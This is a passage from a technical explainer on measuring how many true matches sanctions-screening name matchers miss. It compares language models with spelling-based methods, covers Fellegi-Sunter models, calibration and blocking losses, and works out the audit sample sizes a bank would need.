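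Language models recognise respelled names much better than edit distance does, but they still miss some. Chourasia and colleagues used 50,000 hand-labelled pairs of names from identity checks at Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports company. Edit distance found 70.2% of the true matches, GPT-4o found 92.1%, and a small open model found 98.9% after the company had trained it on the structure of Indian names and then on labelled pairs. Dream11 then stopped reviewing cases by hand and now leaves the remaining misses to customer service. This works because genuine customers will complain if their names fail to match, whereas a listed person whom a bank fails to match will not.

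When two names are in different scripts, spelling methods have almost nothing to compare. Dasanaike linked names of people, organisations and places in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish to their English forms. Two standard linkage programs that rely on spelling found few of the matches. Dasanaike's own system found many. It picks up to 30 candidates by meaning and 30 by short runs of letters, then ranks them. On North Carolina voter records, where names and birth years usually agree, all the methods linked nearly everyone, so a vendor could truthfully report excellent results from such a test even if its system finds few matches across scripts.

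Small language models can miss more than 90% of true matches in a non-Latin script, even when they see both names side by side. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, written in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. When asked in Marathi, the model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin letters and only 8.5% in Devanagari. In a version with 374 pairs in Malayalam, a south Indian language with its own script, it accepted 5.3%. These pairs are harder than most sanctions matches because a pseudonym may have nothing in common with a birth name, and the models had no dates of birth to compare.

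Much of Qwen's failure came from its threshold for accepting a pair as a match. Gopal and colleagues used separate pairs to choose a constant, added it to Qwen's internal score, and tested the change on the Devanagari names of 120 people. Qwen then accepted 80.8% of true pairs, up from 5.8%, and wrongly accepted 5% of pairs of different people, up from 0.8%. A bank that sets one threshold using mostly Latin-script names could therefore miss many matches in other scripts, even when the model ranks them above non-matches. A high acceptance rate for true pairs is weak evidence by itself that a model matches names well. Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of true pairs in Devanagari, but also about three-quarters of the pairs of different people.

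Overall recall can hide missed matches between scripts. In Smith and colleagues' sanctions data, only 3.8% of pairs have Latin script on one side and another script on the other. If these pairs are true matches as often as the rest, a model that missed a quarter of the matches among them would lose only about one percentage point of overall recall. Smith and colleagues found that language models' errors were concentrated in transliterated names and small data-entry differences, but they did not publish recall by script.

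### Differences between groups of people

Studies of medical records have measured recall for different groups of people, mostly with older software. Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, compared a matcher's decisions with human judgments on 62,000 pairs of records from four sources in Indiana. Recall ranged from 70% to 97% across age groups. The range across racial groups is 85% to 99% in the paper's abstract but 58% to 99% in its results section. Some groups were small, with only 30 pairs of Native American patients in one source. Recall was lower in the groups and databases with more missing or conflicting information.

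*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* found that, in the records of children in intensive care, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.59 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 1.35 times as high for Asian patients. For example, if 5% of White patients had a missed match, about 16% of Black patients would.

*Data Linkage*, a review of earlier work, reports that seven of 14 studies found lower linkage rates for minority groups and five found no difference. In one Australian study, locally born mothers had the lower linkage rate because more of them used private hospitals that did not record full names. The differences in these studies often came from the records rather than the algorithm. A bank whose branches record full dates of birth for some nationalities and placeholders for others would create the same kind of gap, whichever matcher it bought.

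### Why a matcher's recall is not the system's recall

The stages of a screening system work in sequence, so their recall multiplies. At the example bank, the candidate search's recall is 95% and the AI matcher's is 84% (80 of 95), so the system's is 0.95 × 0.84, or 80%. With a matcher that had 99% recall, the system would find 94 of the 100 true matches, and with a perfect matcher it would still find only 95.

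When names varied in Huyut's test, the spelling search missed more people than the language models did. The search lost 83 of the 1,200 listed people. The three models each wrongly cleared between 17 and 25 of the remaining 1,117, or 1.5% to 2.2%. A bank that tested only the models would report a miss rate of about 2%, although the whole system missed 8% to 9%. For Turkish spellings of Arabic names, the search alone missed 31%, so the whole system missed at least that many.

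Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, gives a more extreme example from links between subsidiaries and parent companies in US government contract records. Where the two names had no distinctive word in common, seven candidate searches together proposed only 6.8% of the links. Even a perfect matcher would have missed the other 93.2%, because it can only judge pairs that the searches propose. Ownership links fall outside identity matching, so this figure does not measure how often banks miss a listed person.

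A benchmark can leave out true matches that the search failed to find, depending on how its pairs were collected. Smith and colleagues used 755,540 pairs that OpenSanctions' software had proposed, most of which its analysts had then judged, so a true match that the software never proposed can't count as a miss.

The multiplication also requires the matcher's recall on the pairs that this search passes on. When Huyut added embeddings, the search found 22 more listed people, whose names were spelled too differently for the first search to find. A simple rule then checked the spelling score again and discarded nearly all of them, so the number who reached an investigator rose by only two. With language models in place of the rule, it rose by 20 to 22. A better search can therefore lower the measured recall of the next stage, because it passes on harder cases.

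### New models and new prompts

The results of Smith and colleagues give little reason to expect a bank's miss rate to fall when it moves to a newer model or improves its instructions.

| Matcher | True matches missed | Flagged pairs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher | 0.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.3% | 1.6% |
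| Llama-3.1-8B, original prompt | 1.3% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, optimised prompt | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is much newer and more capable than Claude 3 Haiku, but it missed about 14 times as many true matches. It was stricter, so it also raised far fewer false alarms. Miss rates in real screening are probably higher than all of these. About 44% of the true matches in the data join records such as two entries for the same politician's term of office. OpenSanctions' software merged such records automatically once an analyst had merged the politicians. If GPT-4o got all of those right, it missed about 1.6% of the remaining true matches.

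Software produced the optimised prompt for Llama by trying different instructions and examples on 200 pairs. The prompt raised F1, the study's main measure, which combines precision and recall, from 94.1% to 95.9%, but it also more than quadrupled the misses. Allen and Hatfield found negligible differences between prompts with examples, without examples and with step-by-step reasoning. Their pairs were cleaner, and their prompts were different.

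In the Llama example the number of alerts fell, which a bank would at least notice. Misses can also change while the number of alerts stays about the same. GPT-4o flagged 77.1% of the pairs in its test and missed true matches in 0.7% of all pairs, while GPT-5.2 Pro flagged 76.9% and missed true matches in 1.0%. The GPT-5.2 Pro test had only 800 pairs and about eight misses, so the difference could be chance. The two samples may also have differed.

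Suppose the example bank's supplier updates the model. The new version finds 10 listed customers the old one missed but misses 10 the old one found. The bank still has 5,000 alerts, 80 true matches and a 20% miss rate, but 10 of the 20 missed customers are different people. If the new version instead loses 10 true matches and adds 10 false alarms, the bank still has 5,000 alerts but misses 30 listed customers rather than 20.

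Changes like these are plausible because models miss people for different reasons. After excluding 21 customers whose test dates were faulty, Huyut examined each model's errors. A DeepSeek model wrongly cleared 21 listed people, 18 of them because it violated the written policy by treating a small difference in the date of birth as a conflict. A Gemma model wrongly cleared 17, 11 of them because it classified a variant spelling or word order as a different name. A Qwen model wrongly cleared 24, and for 17 of them its own assessment of the name and date should have led it to escalate.

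When a model or prompt changes, a bank can run the old and new versions on the same customers and have staff read every pair that only the old version flagged. This would find the 10 customers the update dropped, but not those that both versions miss.

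## Can a matching model estimate its own misses?

Some matching models give each pair of records a probability of being a true match. If those probabilities are accurate, a bank can estimate its misses by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs its system rejected, without anyone reading a record. Statisticians have developed such estimates for censuses and health records, and the estimates are sometimes close to the truth. Sanctions screening is harder because listed customers are very rare and a bank has confirmed examples only of the matches it caught.

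### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Most of this work builds on a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. It compares two records field by field, using two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors, respellings and name changes keep m below 1. The second, u, is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

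Dividing m by u gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the field agrees among matches than among non-matches. If the field disagrees, the ratio is (1 − m)/(1 − u). Here are invented values for two fields.

| Field | m | u | Ratio if it agrees | Ratio if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.10 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 9,500 | 0.05 |

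The birth-date values are close to real ones from Elections Canada, which keeps the national voter register. Block (2018) reports in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model* that, for a typical birth date, two records of the same person agree fully 98.77% of the time, and records of two different people agree 0.01% of the time.

If errors in one field are independent of errors in another, the ratios multiply. A pair that agrees on both surname and birth date has a ratio of 900 × 9,500, or 8.55 million. Software usually uses the logarithm of the ratio, called the match weight, because logarithms can be added. In base 2, agreement on surname adds 9.8 and agreement on birth date adds 13.2, for a total weight of 23.0. Disagreement on surname subtracts 3.3, and disagreement on birth date subtracts 4.3.

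The model then applies two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one count as matches, pairs below the lower one count as non-matches, and people review those in between. Lahiri and Law (2015) note in *Record Linkage* that for any chosen error levels this rule sends the fewest pairs to review, but that the actual error rates are sensitive to the estimates of m and u. People often set the thresholds by looking at samples of pairs, which *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), a review of the field, calls subjective. A bank usually has only the lower threshold, because a person reviews every alert.

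### One pair at the example bank

The probability of a match depends on how rare matches are as well as on the ratio, so even a pair with a ratio of 8.55 million can be unlikely to match. Suppose the example bank compares its 1,000,000 customers with 15,000 list entries, and each of its 100 listed customers has one entry. Then 100 of the 15 billion pairs are true matches, so the odds that a random pair is a match are 1 to 150 million. Multiplying by 8.55 million gives odds of 0.057 to 1, or a probability of about 5%.

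Counting the pairs gives the same answer.

| Surname | Birth date | True matches expected | Other pairs expected | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 85.5 | 1,500 | 5.4% |
| Disagrees | Agrees | 9.5 | 1.5 million | 0.0006% |
| Agrees | Disagrees | 4.5 | 15 million | 0.00003% |
| Disagrees | Disagrees | 0.5 | Almost 15 billion | Almost zero |

Adding given name as a third field helps a great deal. If given names agree for 85% of matches and 0.5% of non-matches, agreement multiplies the odds of a match by 170, raising the pair's match probability from 5% to 91%.

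### Adding up the misses

Suppose the bank uses only surname and birth date, and flags a pair only if both agree. Under the model, the bank then rejects an expected 9.5 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 14.5 of 100 true matches, a false-negative rate of 14.5%. A shorter calculation gives the same rate, since both fields agree for 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of true matches and the rest are misses.

The shorter calculation uses only the m values. The u values and list size affect the number of false alarms, but the estimated miss rate depends entirely on how often a listed customer's two records disagree. A bank knows very little about this because it tends to miss the listed customers whose records disagree.

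Block's method shows how much the estimate of misses depends on m. It takes all pairs whose names and other details agree to the same degree, including those the system rejected, and counts how many also agree on birth date. Suppose 1,000 pairs have very similar names and 300 of them agree on birth date. Almost none of the 300 would agree by chance. If 98.77% of true matches agree on birth date, as in the voter register, the 1,000 pairs contain about 304 true matches, and a system that required the full date to match would miss 4 of them.

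Now suppose the other list is a sanctions list with many approximate birth dates, and only 60% of true matches agree on birth date. The same 300 agreements then imply 500 true matches, 200 of which the system misses. The bank would see the same 1,000 pairs in both cases. Elections Canada could measure the accuracy of its own birth dates using a sample of 49,000 records, but a bank has no comparable sample of listed customers.

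The example bank's AI matcher rejected 10,000 customers. A model that gives them an average match probability of 0.15% correctly estimates 15 misses, for a false-negative rate of 15/95, or 15.8%. A model that wrongly gives them an average of 0.05% estimates 5 misses, for a rate of 5/85, or 5.9%. The two averages differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, and no reviewer reading individual cases could tell which model was right.

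Neither estimate includes the 5 listed customers whom the candidate search dropped, because the matcher never scored them. Scoring everyone would not solve this. The 985,000 unscored customers make about 14.8 billion pairs with the list, and only 5 of those pairs are true matches. A tiny error in the model's probabilities, added up over that many pairs, would be much larger than 5 matches.

### Fitting the model without labels

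Fellegi and Sunter showed that software can estimate m and u from the files themselves, without anyone labelling pairs as matches or non-matches. Today's programs mostly use a procedure called expectation-maximisation, or EM, which alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that are matches, the software calculates each pair's match probability.
2. It then treats each pair as partly a match and partly a non-match, in proportion to that probability, and recalculates m, u and the share. A pair with a probability of 5% counts as 0.05 of a match and 0.95 of a non-match.

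The software repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This can work because true matches agree on several fields at once far more often than unrelated pairs do by chance. Of the 15 billion pairs, only about 7.5 would agree on all three fields above by chance. If the bank finds 80 such pairs, most of them must be matches, and pairs that agree on nearly every field show how often matches disagree on the rest.

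The method needs at least three fields. Two fields give four patterns of agreement, and the shares of those patterns give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: two values of m, two of u and the share of matches. Many combinations therefore fit equally well, and some imply hardly any misses. Three fields give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is enough to find a solution but not to test whether the model's assumptions hold.

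Even with many fields, the software can give a bad answer. Dasanaike altered North Carolina voter records in controlled ways and tried to link them back to the originals. With half of the surnames replaced and the full record available, fastLink, a widely used program based on the Fellegi-Sunter model, ended up requiring agreement on every field and linked none of the altered records.

### What breaks the estimate

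The assumption that fields err independently causes problems for both non-matches and matches. Resnick (2017) points out that, among non-matches, two people with the same given name are more likely to share a surname too, because names vary by ethnicity. In the three-field example, if 5% of different people with the same surname and birth date also share a given name, instead of 0.5%, the number of non-matching pairs that agree on all three fields rises from 7.5 to 75. The probability that a pair with full agreement is a match then falls from 91% to 49%.

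The model underestimates misses when errors in true matches tend to occur together. Suppose each of three fields agrees for 90% of true matches, and the bank flags any pair that agrees on at least two. If errors are independent, the bank misses 2.8% of true matches. If the errors in all three fields fall in the same 10% of true matches, it misses 10%. Each field's m value is 0.9 in both cases. Errors can occur together because a clerk who writes Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman will probably respell the surname too, and may be working from a document with a different birth date.

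*Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (Winkler, 2007) gives a similar example from data entry. A single keypuncher who learned to override the checks on birth dates could get most or all of the dates wrong in the records that person typed. Winkler, of the US Census Bureau, found that models assuming independent fields often sort pairs well but give probabilities that don't match the real error rates. A bank's model could therefore rank alerts very well and still give a poor estimate of its misses. Models that allow fields to depend on one another can take 100 to 1,000 times as long to fit.

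Rare matches cause a second problem. In the largest of Winkler's test sets from the 1990 US census, 10,096 of the 116,305 pairs were matches, or almost 9%. The share was that high because Winkler compared only people on the same census block whose surnames began with the same letter. Among the example bank's 15 billion pairs, one in 150 million is a match. EM finds the two groups that best explain the patterns of agreement, and if matches are this rare, the smaller group may be something else, such as relatives or people from one community with similar names. In the census files, members of the same household agreed on so many fields that Winkler had to treat them as a third group.

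The share of matches among doubtful pairs can also vary tenfold between places. Winkler suggests, for example, that 0.01% of pairs with no first name or age might be matches in a suburb and 0.1% in a city. Among 10,000 rejected pairs, that would mean 1 missed match in the suburb and 10 in the city.

The third problem arises when a model is used on customers or lists unlike those it was fitted to. An m of 0.9 for surnames might be right for names originally written in the Latin alphabet, while the right value for names transliterated from Arabic might be 0.5. The mix of names on a list can also change within weeks, as it does after a wave of new Russian sanctions, and a model fitted the year before would keep giving the old miss rate.

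Some matching records have too little in common for any model to link them. Winkler's example is a woman who appears in one file as Susan K. Jones, born on 16 January 1964, and in another as Karen Smith, born on 10 November 1975. She changed her surname, uses her middle name, and has a wrong birth date in the second file. Nothing in the two records suggests a match, so a model cannot estimate the number of such people from patterns of agreement. Winkler concludes that without outside information nobody can tell whether a small or a large share of the matches went undetected, and that the problem is harder for business lists. "John K Smith and Company" might appear elsewhere as "JKS Inc", with a post office box instead of a street address.

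### Calibrating match weights on labelled pairs

One response to these problems is to measure how weights relate to real matches instead of calculating error rates from m and u. Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, treated the weights of all pairs as a mixture of two distributions, one for true matches and one for non-matches. They fitted a transformed bell curve to each, using pairs that people had labelled to set the curves' shapes. From the two curves, they could estimate the share of accepted pairs that are wrong at any threshold.

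That share is a false-match rate, but the same curves would also give a miss rate, which is the part of the match curve below the threshold. For example, if the weights of true matches are centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 25, about 16% of true matches fall below it.

The method's main advantage over the original model is that it doesn't need independent fields, but its weaknesses matter more for misses than for false matches. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes* (Haque and Mengersen, 2020) explains that the method relies on people to label pairs, that poor labelled data produce poor estimates, and that the curves may not fit if the weights of matches or non-matches form more than one hump. Suppose 10% of the true matches above are transliterated names with weights around 10, far below the threshold. The miss rate is then about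 24% rather than 16%. The second hump would be hard to see because the few matches in it lie among a huge number of non-matches with similar weights.

In a 2007 paper that was partly a reply to Belin and Rubin, Winkler argues that labelled pairs representative of a whole file are almost impossible to get, especially if staff have only a few days and the right settings differ from region to region. In earlier work, Winkler had combined unlabelled pairs with between 516 and 588 labelled ones, taken from the doubtful pairs near the thresholds, and got fairly accurate estimates of error rates.

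The 2007 method used no labels. It treated pairs with very high weights as known matches and pairs with very low weights as known non-matches, then fitted the model to all the pairs. Winkler tested it on three sets of census files with known answers. The estimates were nearly as good as those from the small labelled samples, except that the curve for false matches was well off in one set, which Winkler could not explain. The share of true matches among the in-between pairs was about 14% in two sets and 37% in the third, and Winkler notes that this share would be hard to determine without labels.

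These files were unusually favourable because the names were of good quality and census staff had found nearly all the matches through repeated review and field visits. Winkler also left out the 1% to 2% of matches that the candidate search had dropped. The paper's "false nonmatch rate" is a false omission rate, not a false-negative rate.

Another approach is SimRate, by Winglee, Valliant and Scheuren. *A case study in record linkage* (2005) describes how existing methods for setting thresholds and estimating errors can give different results. SimRate generates a large number of artificial pairs that agree and disagree on fields as often as observed matches and non-matches do, calculates a match weight for each pair, and counts how many fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Users can see the effect of any threshold. But if the observed matches are mostly easy ones, the artificial matches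 will be too.

### Misses in the candidate search

The methods so far cover only pairs that reached the matcher. In *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, Dasylva and Goussanou (2021) of Statistics Canada estimate how many true matches the candidate search drops. Their method needs no labelled pairs and doesn't assume that errors in different fields are independent.

The method applies when one file is linked to a register that covers everyone in the file and neither contains duplicates, so each record in the file has exactly one true partner. It counts each record's neighbours, meaning the register entries that the search returns for it. A perfect search would return one neighbour for every record. A record with no neighbours is certainly a miss, but a single neighbour could be either the true partner or a stranger who looks similar.

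Dasylva and Goussanou tested the method on accounts opened to apply for jobs in Canada's federal public service. They chose 63,155 people who each had two accounts and a unique identifier, and put one account of each person in the file and the other in the register. The search did not use the identifier. It proposed a pair if the day and month of birth and the last digit of the birth year agreed, and either the given name or the surname had the same Soundex code, which groups names that sound alike in English. They then used the identifier to find the matches the search had missed.

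| Neighbours proposed | Records | Missed matches among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,659 | 1,659 |
| 1 | 53,951 | 116 |
| 2 | 6,875 | 8 |
| 3 | 603 | 1 |
| 4 or 5 | 67 | 0 |
| Total | 63,155 | 1,784 |

The real miss rate was 1,784 out of 63,155, or 2.82%. It can be estimated without the identifier by counting each record's neighbours. Let p be the probability that the search proposes the true partner, and λ the average number of wrong neighbours per record. Records have 1.105 neighbours on average, so p + λ = 1.105. A record has no neighbours when the search misses the true partner and proposes no wrong one, which happens for 2.63% of records. If wrong neighbours occur independently, (1 − p) × e^(−λ) = 0.0263. Solving the two equations gives λ of about 0.135 and p of about 0.970, so the estimated miss rate is 3.0%.

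Dasylva and Goussanou fitted more elaborate versions, in which records fall into one, two or three classes, each with its own values of p and λ. This allows for common names having more neighbours than rare ones. The estimates ranged from 2.98% to 3.03%, slightly above the true value.

The method works so well here because 93% of the misses showed up as records with no neighbours, and every record was known to have a partner. Neither condition holds for sanctions lists. At the example bank, 985,000 customers have no candidate on the list, and only 5 of them are under sanctions.

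*Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) extends the approach to two incomplete lists, to estimate how many people both lists missed. The number of neighbours then depends on the product of two unknowns, the chance that a person is on the other list and the chance that the search finds them if so. To separate the two, the method must either link so loosely that it catches nearly every match, or specify how the fields of matching records agree together. One of the two lists must also include people regardless of their names and other details. A sanctions list clearly doesn't, and a bank's customer base is unlikely to.

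A bank could still use the 2021 method on its own files. If every mortgage customer should also appear in the main customer file, the bank can run its candidate search between the two and count the neighbours. The counts would show how many matches the search loses through typing errors and inconsistent records among its ordinary customers. The bank would learn little about transliterated names, which Huyut's spelling search lost far more often than mistyped ones.

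Published figures for real searches are rare. Dasylva and Goussanou cite one for a list of 176,000 businesses, where the search proposed an estimated 3,050 of 3,219 matching pairs and missed 5.25%.

### Synthetic records

False links are easier to estimate than missed ones. *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) adds invented records to one of the two files and runs the linkage as usual. An invented person has no true match in the other file, so every link to one is an error. If the invented records resemble the real ones, the software should make false links to both at the same rate.

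At the example bank, staff could add 1,500 invented people to the list of 15,000. If 492 customers raised alerts against the invented people, the bank would multiply by ten and estimate 4,920 false alarms among its 5,000 real alerts. This estimate is correct, but the bank could also get it by reviewing the alerts. The method is more useful to researchers who link large files and cannot review the links. Robach and colleagues used it to identify siblings in Dutch birth records, where they had no identifier to check the result against.

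They recommend keeping the invented records to about 10% of the file, since more could change how the software behaves, and repeating the procedure several times to average out chance. They also report that record linkage models often overestimate the probability that two records match, so estimating false links directly from those probabilities would give too low a figure.

The trick doesn't work for missed links. It is easy to invent a person who is not in the other file, but inventing two records of the same person requires deciding how they differ. Real records differ because of typing errors, missing values and changes such as moving house, and the estimated miss rate will depend on how many of these the invented pairs include. If the invented differences are mostly small spelling mistakes, the software will find nearly all the pairs. Boyd, Guiver and colleagues (2022) observe in *A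 Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects* that quality checks typically focus on precision, which doesn't count misses, because false negatives are difficult to measure.

### When the score comes from a language model

A language model that scores pairs from 0 to 100 doesn't calculate m and u, and its scores are not probabilities. In Allen and Hatfield's test, lookalike names mostly scored between 0 and 10. If the example bank's 10,000 rejected customers averaged a score of 3 and the bank read this as 3%, it would estimate 300 misses, although it has only 100 listed customers.

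Calibration turns a model's scores into probabilities. People label a set of pairs, and software works out what share of the pairs at each score are true matches. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of the pairs it gives a probability of 70% are true matches. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, pairs are grouped by the model's stated probability, and the gaps between that probability and the real share of matches in each group are averaged, weighted by group size.

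*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) measured how well calibrated RoBERTa was after training to match records. RoBERTa is a 2019 language model, much smaller than current ones. It almost always gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even on data where it made many mistakes. Its average calibration error ranged from about 0.4 percentage points on academic citations to 5.5 on company records. The best correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal score by a constant chosen using labelled pairs. It cut the error by up to 24% without changing which pairs the model accepted.

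Even the smallest of these errors is too large for estimating misses. If the probabilities for the example bank's 10,000 rejected customers were off by 0.4 points on average, the estimate would be off by 40, twice the bank's real number of misses. On product listings, the average error was about 2 points, but in the worst group of pairs the stated probability differed from the real share of matches by 93 points.

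Dasanaike found bigger errors in fuzzylink, a program that has a language model label some pairs and then trains a simpler model on those labels. Its probabilities were off by an average of 7 points for American voters and 25 points for names in different scripts, where they were too low. Two programs based on the Fellegi-Sunter model were off by only 1 to 2 points for the voters. Recalibrating fuzzylink on a small labelled sample cut its error to about 1 point for both the voters and the names in different scripts.

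But Dasanaike measured calibration only for records that had received a proposed match. Good calibration there doesn't show that the probabilities are right for pairs the system rejected, which a bank also needs to know. For 1,417 of 18,000 names written in other languages, the candidate search missed the correct English record, so Dasanaike's own matcher never scored the true match.

Labelled pairs must also have the right mix of matches and non-matches. Suppose a bank calibrates its model on a benchmark in which half of the pairs are true matches, and 1% of the low-scoring pairs are matches. At that rate, 10,000 rejected customers would include 100 misses. But true matches are far rarer at the bank, where only 95 of the customers who reached the matcher were listed. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.6. The real number is 15, because the bank's listed customers have names that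 are harder to match than those in the benchmark, which a correction for rarity cannot account for.

The cheapest labels are the decisions that reviewers have already made on alerts, and these produce the worst estimates of misses. Suppose the example bank flags every score of 85 or more and finds this among its 5,000 alerts:

| Score | Alerts | True matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 500 | 65 | 13% |
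| 90–94 | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 85–89 | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% |

The share falls by a factor of eight or more at each step. Continuing the pattern below 85 gives at most 0.0125%, or about one miss among the 10,000 rejected customers. The real number is 15, because the missed customers are people like Abdurrahman Haddad, whom the model mistook for someone else and gave a score of 5, rather than people who scored 83 or 84. This is the verification bias that Cronin and Vickers described. Reviewing more alerts, or reviewing them more carefully, would make the table more precise but would not correct the estimate. To calibrate the low scores, the bank would need people to judge a sample of the customers it cleared.

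## How many cleared records must people check?

People can check a random sample of the customers the system cleared and use the share of missed matches in it to estimate the share among all cleared customers. This works whatever software did the clearing. But misses are so rare that the example bank's reviewers would have to check about 138,000 customers to have a 95% chance of finding even one of its 20 misses. At ten minutes each, that would take 23,000 hours.

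Reviewing more alerts cannot replace checking cleared records, because banks with very different miss rates can have identical alert files. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove more generally, in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, that no number of labels on flagged records can establish an upper limit on the number of misses.

### When reviewers find nothing

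Suppose a bank has N cleared customers, m of whom are missed matches, and reviewers check n of them at random. The chance that they find none of the misses is about (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

With N = 995,000 and m = 20, n is about 138,000. Solving for m instead gives the largest number of misses that a clean sample, meaning one with no misses in it, leaves plausible:

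m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − n/N)

By the rule of three, if n checked records contain no misses, the false omission rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a clean sample would come up less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 checks the limit is 0.1%, which still allows about 995 misses among 995,000 cleared records.

| Customers checked | Chance that the example bank's sample is clean | Most misses a clean sample leaves plausible | False-negative rate with that many misses |
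|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 9,900 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 990 | 93% |
| 30,000 | 54% | 97 | 55% |
| 138,000 | 5% | 20 | 20% |

The last column uses the 80 true matches the bank found among its alerts. A clean sample of 3,000 would be the usual result at the example bank, but would also be common at a much worse one. A bank that missed 320 of its 400 listed customers would get a clean sample of 3,000 about 38% of the time.

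The same number of checks can put a much tighter limit on the false-negative rate where true matches are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences as relevant. Reviewers check 300 of the 70,000 excluded sentences and find no relevant ones, so the software missed at most 853. They also check 500 flagged sentences and find 100 relevant ones, so the flagged group contains at least 4,983 relevant sentences. Recall is therefore at least 85%, and the false-negative rate at most 15%. At the example bank, the false-negative rate could still be 99% after 300 clean checks, because the bank has only 80 confirmed matches to compare with the possible misses.

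The required sample is a share of the cleared records, so a law firm with 5,000 cleared records and 20 misses would need to check only about 700 of them.

Even the sample of 138,000 would give only a rough answer. On average, it would contain about three of the 20 misses. If reviewers found exactly three, the best estimate would be 22 misses in total, but anything from 6 to 60 would be plausible, for a false-negative rate of 7% to 43%.

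If the bank wants a guarantee, better sampling can reduce the number of checks only so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit for any audit, including one that chooses each record based on earlier results. Let δ be the chance of passing a system with m or more misses, and β the chance of failing a system with none. An audit that has to work wherever the misses lie must check at least (1 − β − δ) × N/m cleared records on average when the system has no misses. With both chances at 5%, ruling out 20 or more misses at the example bank takes at least 44,800 checks on average when there are none.

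The bank also can't use the same sample to improve its system and then to certify it. If reviewers find three misses, staff might add rules for those three spellings, run the system on the sample again and find no misses. That result wouldn't show how many matches the system still misses elsewhere, because the bank fitted its rules to that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's guarantees require a fresh sample after every such change.

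### Sampling where misses are likely

If the bank accepts an estimate instead of a guarantee, it can check more of the customers who are more likely to be missed matches. Statistics Canada does this when it checks its own record linkage. Its clerks typically review samples of pairs from separate bands of match weight, according to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024).

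The bank has to weight the results because the chance of selection differs between bands. Each miss that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by its chance of being sampled. Suppose 2,000 of the example bank's 10,000 rejected customers scored between 50 and 84, including 5 misses, and the other 8,000 scored below 50, including 10 misses. Reviewers check everyone in the upper band and one in ten in the lower band. On average they find 5 misses in the upper band, which count once each, and 1 in the lower band, which counts as 10. The estimate is 15, the true total. Without weights, the bank would extrapolate from 6 misses in 2,800 checks and estimate about 21 among all 10,000.

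The weights make the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. In this example, the reviewers have a 35% chance of finding no missed matches in the lower band, and the estimate would then be only 5.

Misses are even harder to estimate among customers who never got a score. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 scored and rejected customers plus 30,000 of the 985,000 unscored ones. Each miss they find among the unscored customers counts as about 33. Reviewers have an 86% chance of finding none of the 5 misses in that group, and the bank would then estimate 15 misses in total and a miss rate of 15.8%. If they find one, the estimates rise to 48 misses and 37%.

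Importance sampling takes the same idea further by giving each record its own chance of selection, based on a model's estimate of how informative that record would be. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) applied it to pairs of records to estimate precision, recall and F1. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), Marchant and Rubinstein extended the approach to problems with at least a million non-matches for every match. Their method updates the chances of selection as labels come in, and they prove that its estimates approach the true value as the number of labels grows.

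That proof applies to large numbers of labels, and the efficiency depends on the model. If the model scores Abdurrahman Haddad as an obvious non-match, his record might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being selected. Most audits would not select it, and the few that did would add 10,000 misses to their estimate.

Below-the-line testing is a simpler version, in which staff review cases just under the threshold. Suppose the example bank's threshold is 85, and its staff check the 1,000 customers who scored between 75 and 84 and find 2 misses. The false-negative rate is then at least 2/82, or 2.4%. If they check all 10,000 customers who were scored and rejected, they find 15 misses, and the rate is at least 15/95, or 15.8%. As long as the misses are genuine matches, these figures are lower bounds on the system's false-negative rate rather than estimates of it, because staff have not checked any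 of the 985,000 customers whom the candidate search dropped.

### Sampling whole people

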